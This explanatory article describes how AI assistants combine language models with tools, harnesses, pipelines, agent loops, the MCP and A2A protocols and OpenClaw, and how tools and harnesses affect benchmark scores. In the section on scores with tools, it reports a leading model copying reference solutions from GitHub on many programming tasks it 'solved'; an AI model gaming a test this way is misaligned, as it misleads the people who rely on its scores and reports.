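# Combining AI tools into assistants, and how it affects the spread of capabilities

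## Models, tools and the software that joins them

An AI assistant is a program that does tasks people request in ordinary language, such as answering a question, drawing a chart or booking a table. Most assistants have several components. A language model reads the request, uses other programs such as a search service, a calculator or a company's database, and writes the reply. Such an assistant is a compound system, meaning a system that does a task with several interacting components, at least one of them an AI model.

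*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google DeepMind, defines an assistant more strictly, as "an artificial agent with a natural language interface" whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more fields, in line with the user's expectations. "Function" here means what the developers intend the system to do, so an assistant that sends the wrong email is still an assistant, but a malfunctioning one. The definition excludes calculators and translation programs because they work in a predetermined way. The study also holds that an assistant is a unified agent and more than a collection of mental aids for its user. This claim is about how the assistant behaves, so a program built from many parts could satisfy it.

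### What a language model does alone

A language model takes in text and produces text. It has learned from a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a few digits), and it writes a reply by making that prediction repeatedly. Further training teaches it to hold a conversation and follow instructions. Many newer models also take in pictures and sound, but a model's output does nothing in the world until another program acts on it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the post that announced the first outside tools for the company's chatbot, says that "the only thing language models can do out-of-the-box is emit text".

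On its own, a model has no information about events after its training data ends, so it can only guess about this morning's news or decline to answer. It has no access to a user's email or an employer's files unless someone pastes them into the conversation. It also cannot carry out actions. *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, explains that a model can describe sending an email but needs a tool to send it.

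Arithmetic is a less obvious gap, since the models run on computers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026) tested leading models of 2025 on adding pairs of numbers, with 100 sums at every length from one digit to 100. Without the ability to run code, every model became less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. Some models lined the two numbers up wrongly. Others carried a one when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10. These two kinds of error account for 87.9% of the mistakes made by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those made by GPT-5.

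The carrying slips were roughly independent of one another. If a model slips with probability *p* at each risky column, and a sum has *n* such columns, the chance of a correct total is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 2% chance of a slip and ten risky columns, that is about 82%, and it falls further as the numbers get longer.

One version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could write and run short programs, and its accuracy did not drop as the others' did. It still made mistakes when it did not use the tool, or used it and then copied the answer incorrectly. Such errors come from the connection between two parts, each of which may work well enough by itself.

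Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) report in *Close enough?* that by October 2026 the models inside commercial products had improved at arithmetic and often used a tool for larger calculations, though they could still make mistakes. In their own experiment, they gave five small models 16,991 multiplications to do without tools, none larger than three digits by four. The best model got 60.8% right and the worst 25.0%. The wrong answers tended to be close. For one model the average miss was 1.1% of the true value, which is easy to overlook in an invoice. The same paper lists a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, among the achievements of language models. The comparison is a little unfair, since small models did not produce that proof, but strength in advanced mathematics does not guarantee exact arithmetic, and a calculator is easy to add.

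### The parts that fill the gaps

A knowledge engine computes answers from curated data and formulas instead of predicting likely text. The best known is Wolfram|Alpha. *ChatGPT Gets Its “Wolfram Superpowers”!* (Wolfram, 2023) describes asking ChatGPT how far Tokyo is from Chicago. ChatGPT got the distance wrong on its own in January 2023 but got it right in March, when it was connected to Wolfram|Alpha. Stephen Wolfram, who made Wolfram|Alpha, was promoting a product and chose examples that suited it, but this one is easy to check.

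A search service finds current web pages and passes their text to the model. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* illustrates this with a question about the latest news on the Mars rover, which no model could answer reliably from its training data. An image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, makes a picture from a written description. Code execution means running a program the model has just written, usually in a sealed-off environment. OpenAI's first version ran Python programs without internet access. Code execution helps with arithmetic, because a model that multiplies badly can often write a correct one-line program to do the multiplication.

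Assistants also use ordinary business software, such as calendars, order databases, booking sites and messaging services. Most of it is older than the language models and contains no AI. It matters because it holds the records and carries out the transactions that an assistant's user cares about.

### Harness, tool call, pipeline, agent

A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools, returns the tools' results and manages its memory. Suppose an employee asks an AI office assistant whether she is free on Thursday afternoon. The harness sends the model her question and a description of a calendar tool. The model cannot open the calendar itself, so it writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives the date. The harness then runs the calendar program, adds the two appointments it finds to the conversation and calls the model again. The model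 can then use the appointments to answer her question.

Engineers do not use "harness" and "scaffolding" consistently. Hugging Face, whose website hosts thousands of AI models, uses "harness" in *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* only for the software that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. It uses "scaffolding" for what the model works from, such as its instructions and its list of tools. Others merge the two terms. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, for example, describes the harness as the model's surrounding scaffold. The broader sense is more convenient for comparing whole assistants, since changing either the instructions or the software can alter what the same model gets done.

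In a pipeline, a person or a piece of code fixes the order of the steps in advance. A company might set up a program that transcribes each customer call, has a model summarise the transcript and files the summary in the customer's record. Every call goes through the same steps, whatever the customer said.

In an agent, the model chooses each next step in a loop until it judges the task done. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of booking a restaurant. The assistant asks the user what food she likes and checks her calendar for a free evening. It then searches the web, checks the options with her, and fills in the restaurant's booking form. No one specified this sequence in advance. If the restaurant were full, an agent could search again, whereas a pipeline could do so only if its designer had planned for that case.

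An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are available for anyone to download and run on their own machines. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, one of the five models that Bolton and colleagues tested, is an example. A clinic could run it on its own computer without sending patients' notes to an outside company. To use a closed model, the clinic would have to go through the developer's service or one of the developer's partners, on their terms.

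### From plugins to compound systems

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues at Meta (February 2023) trained a model to decide when to call a calculator, search engine, translation system or calendar, what to send, and how to use the result. The training needed only a handful of demonstrations for each tool.

A month later, on March 23, 2023, OpenAI brought the idea to a consumer product by announcing plugins for ChatGPT, at first for a small number of users. Twelve outside organisations had built one, including the travel company Expedia, the grocery service Instacart, the messaging service Slack and Wolfram. OpenAI added its own web browser and code interpreter. Each outside developer supplied a description of what the plugin did and how to call it, and ChatGPT's software gave the model the descriptions of whichever plugins the user had switched on. Building a plugin could take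 little work. In *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data*, published one day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) described a plugin for his own database software.

With Wolfram's plugin, for example, ChatGPT could send Wolfram's service a question in plain English or a piece of code. If the code produced errors, the model could rewrite it and try again, sometimes several times. It did not always use the tool when it could have. Given a string of DNA letters, ChatGPT guessed what they were but did nothing further with them until the user typed "Use Wolfram".

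OpenAI later discontinued plugins and replaced them with custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose. The practice of connecting models to other software continued. When OpenAI announced plugins, it predicted that open standards for these connections would emerge, and in November 2024 Anthropic published one, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

Researchers were meanwhile using language models to direct other AI models. *Visual ChatGPT* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2023), from Microsoft, connected a text-only model to 22 image models. A user could upload a photograph of a yellow flower and ask for a cartoon of a red flower with the same depth. One image model estimated the depth of the scene, another generated a red flower to match, and another turned the result into a cartoon. The language model worked from file names and written descriptions, without receiving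 the picture itself, and the researchers instructed it to rely on the tools rather than its imagination.

Wu and colleagues chose not to train one model to handle both words and pictures because it would have taken a great deal of data and computation. They also doubted that it made sense to train again whenever someone wanted to add video or speech. Developers have since trained many models that handle pictures directly, but the argument still applies to tools that nobody would want to train into a model, such as a hotel's booking system.

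HuggingGPT, also from March 2023, drew on a much larger set of components. Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) built the system at Zhejiang University and Microsoft and described it in *HuggingGPT*. A language model broke a request into tasks and used the descriptions on Hugging Face to pick a model for each. The software ran the chosen models, and the language model wrote up the results. Human experts judged the system on 130 requests. It resolved 63% of them with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in charge, but only 16% with Vicuna-13b, a weaker open model. Access to a large library of specialist models was evidently of little use without a capable model to direct them. Even with GPT-3.5, more than a third of requests failed, although the passing rates for separate stages were high, at 91% for planning and 94% for choosing models.

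In February 2024 an essay on the blog of the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research Lab named this approach "compound AI systems". IBM's *What are compound AI systems?* credits the essay as an early, clarifying account of the idea and gives the usual reasons for the approach. Large language models are slow, and expensive to develop and run. They lack expertise in particular fields and sometimes fail at tasks that take many steps across several systems. Adding other models and tools, each suited to one role, can therefore work better than relying on the large model alone. IBM sells AI software to businesses, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and combining models can also make a system slower. HuggingGPT had to call its language model several times for each request, and Shen and colleagues list the resulting delay among its limitations.

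By late 2026, commercial models routinely call tools. For example, a programmer can give Claude Opus 5.5 web search by adding one entry to a request, as in the Mars rover example in Anthropic's documentation.

It is not yet settled how much difference joining models to tools makes. A calculator clearly helps a model that adds badly, but it is less clear how much of an assistant's ability comes from its whole set of tools and how much from the model at its centre. It is also uncertain whether combining existing parts lets more people obtain and use a capability sooner than waiting for a better model would. An assistant whose owner can replace the search service, or the model itself, may differ in important ways from a single system that pursues a goal autonomously, or it may behave much like one.

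## How an assistant is assembled from separate tools

Suppose a homeowner wants an illustrated one-page note comparing the energy that a gas boiler and a heat pump would use in her house. In round figures, the house needs 12,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of heat a year. The boiler turns 90% of the energy in its gas into useful heat, while the heat pump draws heat from the outside air and delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity. She has a chatbot, a knowledge engine and an image generator, which are not connected to each other.

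### The note made by hand

She asks the chatbot how to make the comparison, and it suggests dividing the heat demand by each system's efficiency. She types the two divisions into the knowledge engine, which returns 13,333 kWh of gas and 4,000 kWh of electricity. She pastes the results into the chatbot and asks for 250 words of text and a description of a suitable picture. She pastes the description into the image generator, then puts the text and the picture into a word processor.

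That makes five transfers, and she could make a mistake in any of them, for instance by dropping a digit from 13,333. But she sees everything that passes between the tools, so she could notice if the knowledge engine treated her yearly figure as a monthly one. Changing an assumption is tedious. If the boiler turns out to be only 85% efficient, the gas figure becomes 14,118 kWh, and she has to repeat three of the five transfers.

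Her three tools hardly count as a compound system because they interact only through her, and she does the work a harness would do.

### The note from a pipeline

An advice charity that gets this question every day could pay a programmer to connect the same three tools. The program might work like this:

1. The language model reads the enquiry and fills in a form with the two heating systems and the heat demand.
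2. Ordinary code looks up the efficiencies in the charity's own table and sends the two divisions to the knowledge engine.
3. The model writes the text from the results and, in a separate call, a description of the picture.
4. The image generator makes the picture.
5. A layout program puts the text and the picture on a page.

The charity can check its efficiency table once and rely on it for every enquiry. It should probably use the image generator for a drawing of a house but not for a bar chart, because an image generator does not draw to scale and the bars could easily be out of proportion.

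Anthropic calls a pipeline a "workflow", and its *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* compares one to an assembly line, where skilled workers make decisions at their own stations but someone has planned the overall flow. The comparison helps with borderline cases. Suppose the model in step 1 also sorted enquiries into homes and offices, and the program used a different page layout for each. The model's choice would affect later steps, but the system would still be a pipeline because the programmer wrote both branches.

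The pipeline can't properly handle an enquirer who knows that his boiler burned 15,000 kWh of gas last year but doesn't know his heat demand, because the form has no box for gas use. The program might stop with an error, which would at least be obvious. Or the model might enter 15,000 as the heat demand, and the note would then report 16,667 kWh of gas instead of 15,000. The programmer can add a branch for gas bills, but only after learning that people send them.

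### The note from a loop

In the third version, the model chooses which tool to use next. The programmer gives the harness three tools, `compute`, `make_picture` and `make_page`, each with a plain-English description and a schema specifying the inputs the tool accepts.

The man with the gas bill sends his enquiry. The harness passes it to the model along with general instructions and the three tool descriptions. These make up the model's context, the text it has available when it writes. The model writes a call to `compute`, requesting the electricity use of a heat pump that replaces 15,000 kWh of gas. The knowledge engine cannot interpret the request, so the harness returns an error message.

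On the second turn the error message is part of the context, and the model tries plain arithmetic:

```
{"id": "call_2", "name": "compute",
 "input": {"query": "15000 * 0.9 / 3"}}
```

The harness sends the expression to the knowledge engine and adds the answer, 4,500, to the conversation. It labels the answer with the call's identifier, as Anthropic's *Build a tool-using agent* instructs programmers to do. The label is useful for matching results to calls when a model makes several calls at once.

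On the third turn, the model calls `make_picture` with a description of the house. The harness saves the image file and returns a short name for it, `pic_7`. On the fourth, the model calls `make_page` with the finished text and `pic_7`, and gets back the page's location. On the fifth, it writes a short reply to the enquirer and makes no tool call, so the loop ends.

A harness that does this can be very short:

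```
conversation = instructions + tool descriptions + enquiry
repeat up to 20 times:
    output = model(conversation)
    add output to conversation
    if output contains no tool calls:
        show output to the user and stop
    for each call in output:
        if the call is permitted:
            result = run(call.name, call.input)
        else:
            result = "not permitted"
        add result to conversation, labelled with call.id
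tell the user that the limit was reached
```

A real harness must also handle outputs that end for other reasons, such as a length limit or a refusal. The number of turns depends on the task. Anthropic estimates that answering a question about which files a folder contains takes two or three turns, while reorganising part of a program and updating its tests can take dozens of tool calls.

The loop handled the gas bill without a special branch, but it introduced a weakness. In the pipeline, the heat pump's efficiency came from the charity's table. In the loop, the model supplied the figure of 3 itself, from what it had learned in training. An efficiency of 2.5 would have given 5,400 kWh, and 3.5 would have given 3,857 kWh. The knowledge engine does the division exactly, which can make a guessed input look more reliable than it is. The programmer could fix this by offering the table as a fourth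 tool, though the model would still have to call it.

Each turn also requires the model to read more than the one before, because the model keeps nothing between calls and the harness must resend the whole conversation. If the first call contains 2,000 tokens and each turn adds 500, then *n* calls require the model to read 2,000*n* + 500 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens in total. That is 15,000 for the five turns here, but 470,000 for a task of 40 turns. Developers can reduce the processing by caching, or storing the processed form of text that the model has already read. For a simple question, a tool call may not be worth the delay.

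Anthropic points out that the model receives only a tool's schema and results, never the code behind it. The programmer could therefore replace one knowledge engine with another behind the name `compute` without changing the model. However, for a few common operations, such as editing files and controlling a browser, Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful examples that use particular schemas. It reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. A developer who changes either the model or the tool may lose that advantage.

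Where the tools run also matters. In the heating example, they all run under the charity's control. Anthropic runs some tools itself, including web search and code execution, and can do several searches before the charity's program receives anything. This saves the programmer work but gives the charity's own code fewer chances to intervene.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026), a survey of agent design, divides the harness into six parts. All six appear in the heating example, though the listing is only a dozen lines long.

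| Part of the harness | What it does | In the heating example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation interface | Puts results into a form the model can use | Turns the knowledge engine's answer or error into text |
| Context manager | Selects the text that the model receives | Combines instructions, tool descriptions, enquiry and results |
| Control loop | Decides whether to call the model again | Stops after an output without tool calls, or after 20 turns |
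| Action interface | Turns a tool call into a running program | Sends `15000 * 0.9 / 3` to the knowledge engine |
| State and artifact store | Keeps records and files | Holds the conversation and `pic_7` |
| Verification and governance | Checks and restricts actions | Turns down calls that are not permitted |

### The usual building blocks

Most assistants need more than a loop and three tools. The additions below work in both pipelines and agents, and a single product often uses all of them.

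Retrieval supplies the model with documents. The charity may have thousands of pages of boiler manuals, too many to send with every enquiry. A program cuts them into passages in advance and builds a search index. When an enquiry arrives, the program searches for the best matches, and the harness adds them to the model's context. The model can then answer questions about a boiler that was not in its training data. But if the search returns the manual for last year's version of the boiler, the model may write a fluent answer that applies to that version instead of the current one.

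Routing sends each task to the cheapest model that can do it adequately. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, summarises Anthropic's advice, which gives the example of sending easy tasks to Haiku, a small Claude model, and harder ones to the larger Sonnet. If a small model costs 1 unit per enquiry and a large one costs 10, sending 100 enquiries to the large model costs 1,000 units. If a router sends 70 of them to the small model instead, the total falls to 370. Even if the small model fails on ten of its 70 and the large one has to redo them, the total is only 470, plus the cost of the router. However, the large model can redo those ten only if someone or something notices the failures.

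So assistants often check their own work and retry. The checker can be a second model that reviews the first one's output, which Anthropic calls evaluator-optimizer, or it can be ordinary code. In the heating example, a few lines of code could check that the figure on the page matches the one the knowledge engine returned, which would catch the kind of copying error that Bie and colleagues saw in Gemini.

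Suppose a model writes a correct note 80% of the time. A checker catches three-quarters of the faulty notes, never rejects a good one, and allows one retry. Out of 100 notes, 80 are right the first time. The checker catches 15 of the other 20, and the model gets 12 of those right on its second attempt, for a total of 92 correct notes. Of the remaining eight, the checker missed five and the model got three wrong twice. The calculation assumes the second attempt is independent of the first, which is optimistic because a model that misunderstood an enquiry once may well misunderstand it again.

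Memory carries information from one conversation to the next. The harness saves a note, such as the annual heat demand of the homeowner's house, and puts it back into the context when she returns. Because the information is stored in a note and not in the model's parameters, it is easy to inspect and delete, but someone has to keep it up to date. After she insulates the loft, the old figure is wrong, and the assistant will keep using it unless she mentions the insulation or the harness discards old notes.

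A skill is a set of written instructions that the harness loads only when a task calls for it. The charity might have one that explains how to lay out a one-page note, which units to use and which tool to call for the picture. A skill is typically a folder containing a text file that begins with a short summary. Loading skills on demand saves space. Fifty skills of 2,000 tokens each would add 100,000 tokens to every call if all were loaded in full. If the harness instead gives the model a 40-token summary of each and then loads one in full, the total is 4,000.

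A main agent can assign parts of a task to helper agents. It might have one helper look up electricity tariffs and another find installation costs, then combine their reports. Each helper works in its own context, so the pages it reads do not fill up the main agent's. But the main agent receives only what the helpers report. If a helper leaves out that a tariff ends in March, the main agent cannot take that into account.

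### How MCP connects assistants to tools

In the heating example, the programmer wrote the connection to each tool. Another organisation with a different assistant would have to write its own connections to the same tools. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presents MCP, a standard for these connections, as the solution. Anthropic released it with ready-made connections for widely used systems such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Anthropic gave it to a fund under the Linux Foundation that December.

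MCP distinguishes between a host, a client and a server. The host is the AI application, here the charity's assistant. A server is a program that offers tools, and it can run on the same machine as the host or somewhere else. For each server, the host creates a client, which handles that one connection. If the knowledge engine, the image generator and the page maker each have a server, the host has three clients. The process then goes as follows:

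1. Each client sends its server a request named `tools/list`. The server replies with the name, description and schema of every tool it offers.
2. The harness puts these descriptions into the model's context.
3. The model writes a tool call, just as it did before.
4. The host passes the call to the right client, which sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and inputs.
5. The server runs the tool and returns the result, and the harness adds it to the conversation.

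The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard covers only the exchange between the application and the tools. According to its documentation, it does not dictate how an application uses its model. Both pipelines and agents can use MCP, and a host's owner can switch models without changing the servers.

A shared standard reduces the number of programs needed to connect assistants to tools. If each of *M* assistants needs its own connector to each of *N* tools, programmers have to write *M* × *N* connectors. With a shared standard, they write one client for each assistant and one server for each tool, or *M* + *N* programs. For five assistants and eight tools, that is 13 programs instead of 40. For 20 assistants and 300 tools, it is 320 instead of 6,000. Adding another tool for those 20 assistants then requires one new server instead of 20 new connectors.

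The standard does not help when there are very few assistants and tools. One assistant with three tools needs three connectors without it and four pieces of software with it, and two assistants with two tools need four either way. The standard saves work when (*M* − 1)(*N* − 1) is greater than 1. The larger figures probably exaggerate the benefit, because many of the 6,000 connectors would have been useless and nobody would have written them all.

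A standard connection does not settle what a tool's inputs mean, either. One knowledge engine might take kilowatt-hours and another megajoules, so the model has to read the descriptions and adapt, which older software generally could not do. Permissions also still take a lot of work. When the maintainers released the 2026 version, they wrote on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that developers spend most of their integration time on authorization, which means establishing what a client may do.

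### The stateless revision of July 2026

Under the previous version of MCP, a client had to open a session before it could use a tool on a remote server. The client identified itself, the server replied with a session number, and the client included that number in every later request. This was awkward for large services, which run many copies of a server and use a load balancer to distribute requests among them. The load balancer had to keep sending each client to the copy that had issued its number, and the copies needed a shared record of open sessions.

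The July 28, 2026 version of MCP removed sessions and made the protocol stateless, meaning that the protocol itself keeps no record from one request to the next. Each request includes the protocol version, the client's identity and the features the client supports, so any copy of the server can answer it.

Some tasks still need continuity. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post on the release candidate gives the example of a shopping basket. The server creates a basket and returns a `basket_id`, which the model includes whenever it adds an item. The name `pic_7` works the same way in the heating example. The maintainers found that this approach is often more powerful than hidden sessions because the model can pass an identifier from one tool to another. However, the approach depends on the model copying the identifier correctly.

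The revision also removed the need for a server to keep a connection open in order to request user input during a job. For example, a tool that is about to delete three files can now return a request for confirmation, and the client resends the original call with the user's answer attached. A server may request input only while it is handling a request from the client, so users should not receive these questions unprompted. Lists of tools now come with an expiry time, so clients can store them instead of fetching them repeatedly.

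The maintainers are phasing out sampling, a feature that lets a server use the host's model, and advise that servers call a model provider directly instead. Toolmakers whose tools need a language model will therefore have to arrange their own access to one.

Some of these changes are incompatible with older software. A drawback of sharing a standard is that changing it can create work for everyone who uses it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after MCP, the standard previously had no formal policy for removing features, and incompatible changes could arrive without warning. The new policy guarantees at least 12 months' notice before a feature is removed.

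### Agent2Agent

MCP suits tools that perform a defined operation. An assistant might also need to hand a whole task to an agent that belongs to someone else. Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for this purpose in April 2025 and transferred it to the Linux Foundation two months later.

An agent that uses A2A publishes an Agent Card, a document describing what it can do and how to reach it. If a heating installer had an agent that prepares quotations, the homeowner's assistant could read its card and send it the details of her house. The installer's agent might ask about the size of her radiators before returning a price. It would choose its own steps, and neither side would need access to the other's internal records.

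The two protocols overlap. The installer could also put its agent behind an MCP server and offer it as a tool named `get_quote`. The homeowner's assistant would then call it just as it calls a calculator, even though another model would be making decisions behind it. Guo and colleagues include calls to helper agents in the same part of the harness as calls to ordinary tools. A2A is more useful when the exchange goes back and forth, or when the agents come from different companies and have to find each other first.

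### Who does the joining

Sometimes the assistant's vendor connects the tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) mentions a directory of more than 950 MCP servers that Claude's users can choose from. In a business, an administrator can approve a connection once, and employees then have it the first time they log in, without having to know what MCP is. The vendor still chooses the model and the harness.

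Developers also connect many of the tools. Anthropic reports that the vast majority of tool use on its platform involves tools that developers define themselves, usually to reach their own databases and business software. The charity's programmer is in this position because no vendor's directory would have included the charity's table of boiler efficiencies.

Users can also build their own assistants. With a no-code automation service such as Zapier, a user builds a pipeline by picking a trigger and a series of actions from menus. For example, when an email arrives, the pipeline might have a model summarise it and then save the summary in a spreadsheet. Self-hosted personal assistants go further, because the user runs the harness on her own machine and can give it an open-ended task.

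OpenClaw, a prominent example, is free for anyone to use and modify. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025 under another name. Its central program, the Gateway, runs on the user's computer and manages conversations, tools and connections to messaging services. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes three layers. The "channel" layer connects WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and similar services to the Gateway, so the user can reach the same assistant with a voice note on one and a text on another. The "brain" layer holds the assistant's instructions and its connection to one or more models. The "body" layer contains the tools.

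To set up OpenClaw, the user installs the package and runs a command that starts onboarding. According to the project's instructions, OpenClaw then checks that it has access to a model, creates a workspace and configures the Gateway. The user sends a message to confirm that it works. After that, the homeowner could use her phone to ask for her heating note. The Gateway would pass the request to the model she had chosen, which could use a skill for one-page notes and whichever image generator she had connected.

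She could choose Claude, Gemini or an open-weight model running on her own computer, so "self-hosted" describes the harness but not necessarily the model. freeCodeCamp describes the models as interchangeable, and any of them can be connected to the harness. They would not necessarily do the job equally well, as HuggingGPT's results with two different models in charge showed.

OpenClaw 2.0 came out on August 30, 2026. The project credits 933 contributors, 569 of them new, with more than 16,000 sets of changes. One of the main aims was easier installation. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) explains that the setup program can now detect resources the user already has. The user still has to decide which accounts to connect. The assistant needs broad access to those accounts to be of much use, and that access creates security risks.

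People can share what they build without sharing any software. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes gstack, a set of instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, written and published by Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator. It defines 15 roles, including an engineering manager, a designer and a security officer. Each role is a text file that the user calls up with a typed command. The roles are closer to skills than to helper agents, although the article presents them as turning one person into a team. Typing a command gives the model a different set of instructions, and a second agent is involved only if the software runs that role in its own context.

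## How much ability a combination adds to its parts

Model capability is what a model can do alone, and system capability is what it can do with its harness and tools. In Bie and colleagues' test, running programs made the system better at addition without making Gemini itself better at carrying ones.

The boundary between what a model can do alone and what its tools add is slightly blurred. "Alone" usually means that the model receives a question, can write out its reasoning, and has to answer without calling another program. But Anthropic trains Claude on examples that use particular tools, so some of what it has learned helps only when it has those tools.

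The gain from giving a model tools is easily confused with the gain from choosing one harness over another. A model without tools can't open the files of a program it is supposed to repair, so almost any harness makes a large difference. Two harnesses that both let it open, edit and test the files may give nearly the same results. Tools could therefore be essential even if harnesses turn out to be interchangeable, and a large gain from tools is little help in choosing a harness.

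### With and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. AI developers often test models on it both with and without tools. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) collected these scores from the developers' documents.

| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
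| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 |

Tools raised the weakest model's score by the most percentage points, but that model also had the most wrong answers to fix. For each of the four models, the net gain was between 13% and 18% of the questions it missed without tools. GPT-5.5 with tools did better than Opus 4.8 without them, and Opus 4.8 with tools did slightly better than Mythos Preview without them.

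The newer Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). That is 9.7 points above Mythos 5 with tools, a larger gain than any Claude model in the table got from adding tools. Changes to the tools may account for part of the difference.

A score "with tools" can also reflect help other than tools. *Humanity's Last Exam*, by hugobowne, reproduces Anthropic's description of the test for Mythos Preview. The model could search the web, fetch pages and run code, but the harness also condensed its context every 50,000 tokens, which let it use up to 3 million tokens on a question. Some of the 7.9 points may come from this larger token allowance.

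Search can also raise a score without making the system much more useful on new problems, because the answers to a public exam may be on the web. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had another model read the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if it came from such a site. These precautions matter a great deal in programming tests, where the correct fix is often public. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model that copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of them.

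How much tools add depends heavily on the task. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives results for a test of 100 real-world requests about PDF files. Fable 5 fully passed 29.8% of them. An internal harness raised this to 72.7%, and Python tools raised it to 87.6%. A program can probably extract and add up a column of figures more reliably than a model can read it off a page, whereas many exam questions depend on knowledge and reasoning that no program supplies.

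### Compute-equivalent gain

An eight-point gain on an exam is hard to compare with a 58-point gain at handling PDFs. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which training computation would have to increase to raise a score as much as a given addition does.

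The gain from an addition is *C*′/*C*, where *C* is the computation used to train a model that is tested with the addition, and *C*′ is the estimated computation needed to train a model that reaches the same score without it. If a model with a calculator scores 55% on a mathematics test, and a model without one would need five times as much training computation to reach that score, the calculator's gain on that test is 5.

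Davidson and colleagues worked from published results instead of running experiments, and those results often gave them only a lower limit on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a tool-using model from Schick and colleagues with 6.7 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain from Toolformer's tools on those tests was more than 20. On question answering, Toolformer beat only a model with about seven times its training computation, so the lower limit there is about 7.

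Most of the additions in the survey improved a model as much as training it with more than five times the computation would have, and some were equivalent to more than 20 times. Teaching a model to use a web browser was equivalent to more than 13 times the training computation on a test of factual questions. Building an agent around a model was equivalent to more than 10 times on a programming test, although the agent cost about 80 times as much to run. Any extra training that an addition needed usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A small company that could never have afforded to train a model with five times the computation might therefore have been able to get a similar improvement on one kind of task.

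The restriction to one kind of task matters because more training tends to improve a model at nearly everything, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic. The survey also covered additions that don't involve combining tools, and one of these produced its largest figure. Teaching a model to follow instructions raised its scores on tests of instruction following as much as training it with more than 3,900 times the computation would have, but it gave no benefit on many other language tests.

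The estimates have other weaknesses. If a developer trained the larger model inefficiently, a better-trained model could have matched the smaller model's score with less computation, so the true gain is lower than the estimate. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any individual figure, but thought that together the figures gave a fair picture of a typical addition. They did not know how the gains would change as models grew, or how large the gain from several additions together would be. All the figures come from models much weaker than today's.

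The unit also does not work when a tool supplies private information. Connecting a model to the heating charity's unpublished efficiency table adds ability, but no amount of training would teach the model the table's contents, so the gain has no finite value in training computation.

### One harness against another

Most comparisons of harnesses use programming tasks because a computer can grade them. In SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 tasks, an agent receives the code of a real program and a bug report. It has to fix the bug, and hidden tests check the fix.

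Zhang, Xu and colleagues argued in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (May 2026) that the harness often matters more than the model when the models are of similar ability. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses on 100 of these tasks, testing every combination twice. The minimal harness could not compress a long conversation, retry a failed tool call or recover from a mistake. The middle one could compress and retry. The full one also checked the model's work at every step and could return to an earlier state.

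Moving from the minimal harness to the full one raised GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and the other two models' scores by 8.5 points each. Switching models within the same harness changed the score by only 2.5 to 5 points. The variance due to the harness was 7.8 times the variance due to the model.

The design makes a high ratio likely because Zhang and colleagues chose models that were close together in a public ranking, and a harness that can't retry a failed call sets a low starting point. They limit their thesis to models of comparable ability and don't present 7.8 as a general figure. They also found that a pair of models swapped places in six of nine possible comparisons, but two of those six depend on Kimi K2.6's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 in the middle harness, a difference of one attempt out of 200.

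In October, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reran their own combinations unchanged to test whether swapping the harness made more difference than a rerun, a control that earlier studies lacked. An agent does not do exactly the same thing every time, so its score varies slightly between runs of the same set-up. Liu and Han cite earlier work by Bjarnason and colleagues, in which the scores from ten runs of one unchanged set-up spread over as much as 6 points.

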